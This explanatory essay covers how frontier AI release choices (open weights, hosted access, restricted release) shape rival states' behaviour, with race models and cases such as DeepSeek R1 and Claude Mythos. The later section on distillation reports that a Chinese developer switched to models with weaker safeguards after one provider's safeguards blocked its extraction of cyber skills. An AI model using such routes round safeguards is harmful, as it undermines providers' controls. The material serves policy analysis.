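# Geopolitical consequences of deployment decisions for advanced AI systems

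## What a deployment decision is and why states respond to it

A deployment decision is a choice about who may use an AI model, when, where, for what and in what form. Examples include launching a chatbot to the public, keeping a model for the company's own engineers, and putting a model's files online for anyone to download. The decisions that matter most abroad come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

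Other states respond to these decisions by pushing their own developers to move faster, copying or banning the model, or looking for a domestic supplier. Armed forces ask for access. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute study, governments began to treat frontier models as strategic assets in 2026. Before then, most had regarded them as services that anyone in the world could buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the newer view in US policy too. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, describes AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

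### Several choices at once

A company that releases a model decides at least when to release it, who can use it, in which countries, for what purposes and in what form. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model went first to a small group of partners, the Trump administration had to approve the customers, and OpenAI hoped to make it more widely available within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Providers usually put their contractual rules on permitted uses in a separate usage policy. OpenAI's contracts with the US Defense Department exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

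The answers can differ for the same model. DeepSeek made this explicit in December 2026 in a policy that assesses its online service and its downloadable files separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the online service does not authorise releasing the files for download. The policy is an example of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how the policy works. DeepSeek compares each candidate with existing models in four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control). It may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open reference model. A model that matches or beats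 the reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek requires documented evidence of a safety margin below its own red lines.

### The five forms

For other states the form matters most, because it fixes how much control the developer keeps after launch.

Internal deployment is the use of a model only within the company that built it. In the extreme case, Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, only a select group within the company knows that the model exists. A restricted release gives access to a selected group, often people who defend computer systems, before or instead of the public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. Hosted access is the use of a model that runs on the provider's computers, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other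 software send requests to the model. A government version is a model that a developer supplies to a state under separate terms, sometimes on the state's own classified networks.

Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which the developer publishes for download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that "open source" traditionally covers the code, data and methods too, and that many "open" AI releases leave some of these out.

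| Form | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it withdraw access? | Can it exclude a country? | Can a rival copy the model directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, nobody outside has access | Only by theft |
| Selected partners | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through the choice of partners | Only by theft, or a leak if partners hold copies |
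| Public hosted access | Yes | Yes | In part; intermediaries can resell access | Only by theft, but a rival can train on the outputs |
| Government version | Depends on the contract and on whose computers run it | Depends on the same two things | Yes | Only by theft or a leak |
| Open weights | No | No | No; a licence can forbid use but hardly prevent it | Yes |

Excluding a country from a hosted service can be difficult. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, the company had no technical way to sort customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Fried recounts.

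A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Users allegedly put Meta's open-weight models to Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this, and Özcan and colleagues cite the case to show how little licence terms can do. The provider's filters run on its own servers and are not part of the download, so DeepSeek now plans to test models it may release for download with those filters off. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that once the weights are public, there is also no company left for a supervisor to work inside.

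### Where the idea of controlled release came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI chose this staged release because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse, and wanted to study each size before publishing the next. The company found little evidence of misuse, but it also found that the delay achieved less than it might have hoped. Two groups of students independently replicated GPT-2, and one published a similar model. The paper acknowledges that once OpenAI had described the system,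 motivated outsiders could reproduce it whatever the company withheld. It also briefly mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought that OpenAI had been controlling the wrong thing by holding back the larger files. This is selective disclosure of information, and no level of disclosure permits a technology's good uses while preventing its bad ones. Users either know too little to run the model at all or know enough to run it for any purpose. Structured access instead lets people use the tool without the files they would need to rebuild it. The developer limits who may use the model and for what, and also limits modification and reproduction, since anyone who can retrain a model can remove the limits on its use. This works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch what customers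 do, change the rules later and close accounts.

Solaiman arranged release options as a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a system becomes more open, more outsiders can audit and study it, but the developer can do less about misuse. A system can also become more open than its developer planned. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

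The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answered that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments could set the rules of access. He also saw a benefit in companies being able to refuse service to governments that want AI for political repression. Officials in a country that imports its AI might instead worry that a foreign firm could decide which states may have the technology.

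### Four routes from a release to a state's behaviour

A release can change what a state does by four routes: information, transfer, dependence and power.

Information is the easiest for a rival state to obtain, because it doesn't need access to the model. It can learn from a credible demonstration that something is possible and that its own developers are behind. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, and Chinese laboratories rushed to release their own models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's releases caused similar alarm in the United States in 2025. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist testifying to a US House committee, compared them with the challenge of 1957, the year of Sputnik, and asked for bold investment. Rivals can also learn from a model that a company withholds, if the company explains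 why. How much they learn is less clear, because developers need to fund their training costs and may therefore have a reason to exaggerate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that some announcements about the dangers of frontier AI are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt".

Transfer means that the rival gains the capability itself. A rival can simply download open weights, and many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's open-weight Llama. If the model is hosted, a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the more capable one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reports that observers widely credit distillation for recent Chinese progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories dispute this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways a rival can gain the capability, including theft, leaks, access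 through intermediaries, independent development and releases by other firms.

A rival needs only a substitute for the original model, which can be a copy or any other model that is good enough for the use in question. A model may be good enough for finding software flaws but useless for running an intrusion unaided. In Commey's mathematical model, each channel *j* delivers a substitute at a constant rate λ*ⱼ* per year. If the channels are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). To use invented numbers, if distillation alone and theft alone would each take a rival two years on average, the expected wait with both channels open is one year. A developer that blocks distillation completely would double that wait, but the rival would still be expected to get a substitute eventually. The independence assumption is strong because it rules out shocks that hit several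 channels at once.

The observable result is the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Estimates Tom's Hardware collected in late 2026 range from three to nine months. The lag in the one skill a defence ministry cares about can be longer or shorter than the average over many tests.

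Dependence on foreign AI models affects friendly states more than rivals. A ministry or bank that builds its work on a hosted foreign model relies on both the provider and the provider's government. *Sovereign by necessity?* names government interdict and market forces as reasons the supply can fail. This dependence gives the provider's home state leverage and gives the customer's state a motive to find another source. Open weights reduce this dependence because a downloaded copy keeps running whatever the developer does next.

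Deployment decisions affect states most directly through power, because armed forces and intelligence services use the model themselves. Anthropic's Claude received authorisation for classified US networks in July 2025, and the company's later dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use showed that a state can also worry about depending on domestic companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that armed forces cannot rely on a vendor that is free to change or withdraw a mission-critical service, whatever the vendor's current policy. Foreign governments see the same contracts and have to assess what the model adds to a rival's capabilities.

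### Why a company's choice looks like its government's

A foreign government has some reason to hold the United States responsible for what OpenAI or Anthropic does, because the US government can stop a release. Its strongest tool for doing so is the export control, a legal restriction on transferring goods, technology or access to foreign countries or persons. Governments have mostly applied such controls to AI chips, but the idea of covering models predates the events of 2026. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted every country into three groups and regulated the storage of advanced model weights as well as chip sales (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Shortly before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had already signalled that it would repeal it. A year later, the Trump administration used an export control directive against Anthropic's hosted models.

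Softer pressure is harder to see from abroad. Executive Order 14409 provides for a government review of up to 30 days before the release of a covered frontier model. The US government uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licence, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol fits that description rather well, since OpenAI restricted the model at the administration's request while saying that such a process should not become the default.

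In mid-October 2026 the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell a company's own restriction from one that officials had asked for. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter to government institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

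Companies also encourage states to see their releases in national terms. When OpenAI published open weights in August 2025, it wrote that American open models help "expand democratic AI rails", a phrase that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* quotes as the geopolitical rationale. States view Chinese firms' products in national terms even when the firms don't encourage it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that cited national security and data handling when they restricted DeepSeek's app on official devices.

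This reading is often wrong about who decided what. Anthropic took its own government to court in 2026, and *Who Can Say No?* describes a chain from model to computing power to application that crosses borders and that no single organisation controls entirely. But a planner in a foreign ministry probably cares more about who could make the next decision than about who made the last one, and the June 2026 cut-off was strong evidence on that question.

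### Opposite effects from one choice

The same cut-off shows why these decisions can't be ranked on a single scale from "safe" to "dangerous". It closed a channel of transfer to rivals, at least for a while. It also gave friendly governments a reason to stop relying on American models when official US policy was to spread them worldwide. Brookings argues that the administration had badly damaged its own export strategy.

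Publishing a model's weights, unlike hosting the model, gives it to rivals. It also gives importing countries a supply that nobody can switch off, which may win over users who would never trust a foreign server. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US federal framework takes a hands-off approach to open models. A restricted release slows transfer, but the developer has to explain the restriction and so advertises the capability. A government version strengthens the home state but may make foreign customers warier of the vendor's other products.

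These effects also arrive at different speeds. News of a capability reaches other countries on the day it is announced, and followers have recently taken some months to match it. A government that decides to build its own supply after a cut-off will probably need years. A developer that judges a release by reactions in the first few weeks will therefore mainly see the effect of the information and little of the effect on dependence.

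## How a release affects the pace of rivals

Once a rival knows that a capability is possible, it has one less reason not to invest in it. It may also learn roughly how the developer achieved it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* recounts that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that some of the model's cybersecurity skill had emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. A competitor could conclude that it needed a better general model more than a special cyber programme. Published test results also let the competitor estimate how far behind it is. The Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart, which ChinaTalk translated, remarked that Anthropic was telling people exactly how strong its strongest model was while refusing to let them use it.

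A developer that announces a model without releasing it reveals less about its methods. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, warned in April that once companies stop offering their best models to the public, trailing laboratories will struggle to learn how those models work, let alone train on their outputs.

A release can attract funding to rival projects, because work that looked like a gamble now looks like catching up. It can also lead a government to drop rules that it thinks would slow its own developers. The effect on safety effort is harder to see from outside, and most of the formal work on AI races is about this effect.

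### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

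A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that both capabilities are public knowledge. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. The laggard has to make up that gap by taking fewer precautions, so it can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. If it does this, it wins and succeeds with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

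*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. If its lead, Δ, is at least *e*, it can be totally safe and still win.

If *e* = 0.4 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard could win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.3, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it, so it gains nothing by trying. If the lead were only 0.1 and the leader stayed at 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 from letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster to 75%.

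In this model, a release that helps a rival catch up reduces the lead, Δ. Alarming coverage of what the rival might do with the technology raises *e*, and doubling *e* does exactly as much damage as halving Δ. An announcement that only reveals who is ahead changes what the teams know, which Armstrong and colleagues treat separately, but leaves Δ and *e* unchanged.

They compare three conditions. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level, which for two teams is μ/2*e* (up to 1). Here μ is the highest capability a team can have, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than skimping on precautions. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The third condition is the public one above. The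 paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.4, μ = 0.5) | 38% | 76% | 59% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but no real developer is completely ignorant of its own capability. The more realistic comparison is between the last two columns, private and public information, and which of them is safer depends on the row. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that more information increases the danger, but later acknowledged that public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skimping on safety speeds up development a lot.

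### What drives the result

The jump from 50% to 75% depends heavily on assuming that the higher score always wins. If cutting corners only slightly improved a laggard's odds, the laggard would have less reason to try it, and the leader would have less reason to respond. The model also requires an indivisible prize, so it does not apply to a company that can come second and still earn billions.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it hurts them all equally. Only the winner's carelessness can cause one. Finally, each team chooses once and capability is fixed throughout, so the model leaves out investment. It can represent a laboratory that shortens its testing after a rival's launch, but not a government that doubles the laboratory's budget. The percentages show a direction and shouldn't be read as forecasts, because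 a lead of 0.2 can't be converted into months.

### When rivals are safer for knowing more

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the first assumption. In their version luck matters too. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

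The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. An edge of 0.1 in *k* gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 65% chance when *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, the certainty that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below roughly 6 and riskier when it is above that. They suggest that states will see a race as more decisive when they expect fast, predictable progress. If so, an announcement can do harm by making progress look predictable, even if it reveals nothing new about who is ahead.

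The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start racing. But Soviet secrecy about long-range missiles backfired. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they show that the mechanism is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

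A larger lead may not always reduce risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts the formula Δ/*e*, in which a bigger lead always helps.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to "more information is worse", using a model in which firms can react to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own slower rate. Whenever the better AI model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the equilibrium is mutual restraint rather than racing at full speed. In between,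 both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In their numerical example for the middle range, a firm with a slight lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, only slightly less than the 0.345 that racing is worth. If both firms start level and keep to the safe pace, each gets 0.400, an outcome both would prefer but neither can bring about alone.

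Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At moderate risk, firms keep holding back only if the delay between progress and deployment is short enough, because a firm that cheats during a long delay can build a big lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about firms that want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When these firms can't monitor each other properly, the race becomes a war of attrition.

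The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes mostly from whether rivals choose once or repeatedly. A team that chooses once can use information about its rival only to get ahead of it, while firms that meet again can use that information to check that the other side is keeping its commitments. Frontier developers release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation. However, it assumes that a firm can detect and punish a rival that abandons restraint, and a launch is late and incomplete evidence of what a laboratory has built.

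Evidence on how people behave is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Each unsafe move also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. There was no significant difference in how careful people were between the 60% and 90% maximums, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

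Afterwards the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, which came from 338 people. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest statistical models. This fits the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one specification and not significant in another. However, the players were not running laboratories, and they risked only their own winnings.

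### DeepSeek R1 and the American response

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights and a paper on the training method, so American laboratories could learn about as much from R1 as rivals ever learn from a release. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, though he also welcomed cheaper AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that his company would bring some releases forward. At the end of the month he conceded on Reddit that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and the company published open weights that August.

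Altman's promise is the closest thing to a documented effect on pace, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI launched its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Altman had already said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in a couple of weeks, so R1 can't have advanced the launch by much.

Several other moves that people often connect with R1 were also already under way. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, the day after R1 appeared, too soon to be a response. Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order the same day R1 was released. US controls on advanced chips for China go back to 2022 (The Straits Times, *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). Investors initially sold Nvidia shares, fearing that cheaper training would need fewer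 chips, rather than treating R1 as the start of a spending race.

R1 clearly caused the alarm. It also probably contributed to OpenAI's change of position on open weights, given what Altman said and when he said it. There is much less public evidence that R1 made American laboratories train faster, and none of these events shows a laboratory cutting its safety testing because of R1.

### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

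Mythos is a cleaner test of how information about a model affects rivals' pace, because Anthropic announced the model without releasing it to the public. Chinese laboratories had no legitimate access to it and therefore had little chance to copy it.

The first reactions in the Chinese technology press were fairly calm. ChinaTalk described the mood as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims. Some commentators were more interested in the business model. Founder Park compared it to collecting protection money, and Cyber Zen Heart took the high price as a sign that the best models would become more expensive.

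The best-known call for a Chinese equivalent to Mythos came on 24 June from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said a Chinese version would provide deterrence. Zhou complained in particular about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations access for defensive work. He argued that American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese software for flaws, while Chinese organisations couldn't even look at it.

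Zhou had a commercial interest, since at the same conference he launched Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws that he called "China's version of Mythos". According to The Straits Times, the company said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of them confirmed by Chinese authorities, but Reuters could not verify this. Zhou admitted that Chinese models still lagged by 20 to 30% in basic capability. His company made up for this by combining models with security expertise, vulnerability databases and automated tools. A security company would already have had much of that material, and the launch came only eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. 360 might have built the tool even without Mythos, which may have affected only its marketing and how soon it launched.

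Chinese officials also worried that models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Outlook India, relaying Reuters, reported fears that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen listed six AI risks, the first of which was the threat to political and ideological security.

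AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported in October that Mythos had prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. That is decent evidence that Mythos affected what they chose to build, but an effect on China's overall pace is harder to find. Beijing had pursued technological self-sufficiency for years, and the chip controls had given it a much stronger reason to do so than any single model could. Beijing's possible sanctions on American AI companies were contingency plans in case Washington punished Chinese companies for copying American models, and sources told The Business Times that no immediate action was in preparation.

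The predicted cut in safety does not appear here either. Zhou did say that China could not wait until its models had caught up, but he meant that it should start looking for vulnerabilities, which defenders also need to do. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 added conditions to the release of its strongest models. The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel in September, a few months after Mythos had alarmed both of them. Outsiders would not know if a Chinese laboratory had shortened its testing, so the lack of evidence for a cut counts only slightly against the model that predicted it.

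### The American order that Trump pulled

The United States provides the clearest case of a government trading scrutiny for speed. On 21 May 2026, Trump pulled a draft of what became Executive Order 14409, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft reportedly requested as much as 90 days of government access before a covered model's launch. The version he signed twelve days later reduced this to 30 days but kept the core of the draft, including the classified review.

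The law firm is summarising press reports of the president's thinking, so the motive is less certain than the dates. But Trump gave this reasoning himself two months later, when he told reporters he didn't want to restrict AI companies so much that "we come in second to China".

No particular Chinese release seems to have prompted the shorter review. The administration had preferred light regulation since January 2025, and the president might have shortened the review even without a foreign rival to cite. The administration had written the order under pressure from American releases of models that could find serious software flaws. Those releases therefore increased government scrutiny, although concern about Chinese competitors later reduced it somewhat.

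The 60 days also might not have protected much of a lead. A company can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one. A longer review would delay sales and public use, but it would slow research only indirectly, by delaying revenue and customer feedback. Fear of losing the lead changed policy in this case, although no one had shown that the lead was at stake.

### Whether there is a race at all

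People who think the "race" is largely a story start from that gap between fear and evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) among those who argue that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation over responsible AI. The events above partly support the sceptics. A race needs a shared goal, but Zhou explicitly declined to pursue what he called the strongest model, computing power and chips, and Chen worried first about political control. Talk of a race also suits those who gain from it, such as a security company launching a product or an AI developer that wants to avoid regulation.

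Supporters of racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they probably overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race, which would imply that a government that announces a race helps to create one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

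One reply to the claim that the AI race is only a narrative is that a false belief can start a real race. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that powerful AI would give the United States lasting dominance, but they argue that adversaries might still fear this and develop AI recklessly to keep pace. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by the private company Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

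Another reply is that the danger doesn't require Washington and Beijing to want the same thing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Building such a system is faster without regard for safety, so the least cautious developer may be the first to succeed. This reasoning is stronger than the count, because few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today.

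Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of shared risk probably offers the best way to think about this dispute. They wrote about firms but suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the shared risk is low, both sides race regardless of the rhetoric, and the sceptics are wrong to blame it. In the middle range, a government that expects its rival to race will race too, and its expectation will turn out to be correct. The sceptics would then be right that the rhetoric matters, but a government that stopped believing it would still lose by slowing down alone.

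## How released capabilities reach rival states

The announcement of Mythos gave rivals a reason to want such a model without giving them the model itself. What a rival can do with a capability depends heavily on how the rival obtained it.

### Downloading open weights

A rival that downloads open weights gets a complete working model, which it can keep and retrain. The rival usually lacks the training data and much of the code, so adapting the model is far easier than building the next one. It also needs skilled staff and expensive hardware. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, and ran it on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. An agency with thousands of users would need many such servers.

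The developer's main decision is which model to publish. OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a hosted model two days later. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the open model 140.8 points and GPT-5 150.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That gap of 9.2 points compares with about eight between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so rivals got a model clearly weaker than OpenAI's best.

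American developers now have less influence over this channel, because the strongest open models are Chinese. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and by March 2026 other developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A state with no frontier developer of its own can download these models as easily as an American start-up can. The models are also capable enough to cause concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

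### Distilling hosted models

Distillation gives a rival its own model that imitates part of what the original does, but not the original's weights or safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a competitor can acquire a capability this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing it. The rival still needs a decent model to start from, chips to train it on and engineers who can clean the data.

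Public hosted access opens this channel, and a restricted release narrows it. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which the public can use. Of course, Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices. For its public models it gave these counts, to which the last column adds a rough average:

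| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million, close to the "nearly 200 million" in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. They cover such different periods that the totals are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily average, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. In February, Anthropic had counted just over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek,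 MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The later total is about twelve times as large mainly because it includes Alibaba, which accounts for four fifths of it and was not in the February count.

The counts also don't measure how much any Chinese model improved. Anthropic says some of the companies also used Claude to grade other models' answers and to help with research, so not all of the exchanges became training data. Anthropic does claim that Claude's outputs helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

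Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its flagship of July 2026. It told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its delayed model. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't tie the exchanges to K3. Anthropic's account does have some official support. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI, of systematically mining American models since 2024. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can develop a better architecture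 and still train its model on another company's outputs.

A distiller hindered by one developer's safeguards can switch to another developer's models. According to Anthropic, Z.AI gave up on distilling cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, after safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says Z.AI's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. One of Reuters' unnamed sources similarly said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta. Tighter safeguards at a single developer therefore do more to protect that developer's lead than the lead of the United States.

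### Buying access through intermediaries

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it also excluded any company, wherever based, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in unsupported countries such as China. It did so to stop Chinese groups from buying access through foreign subsidiaries.

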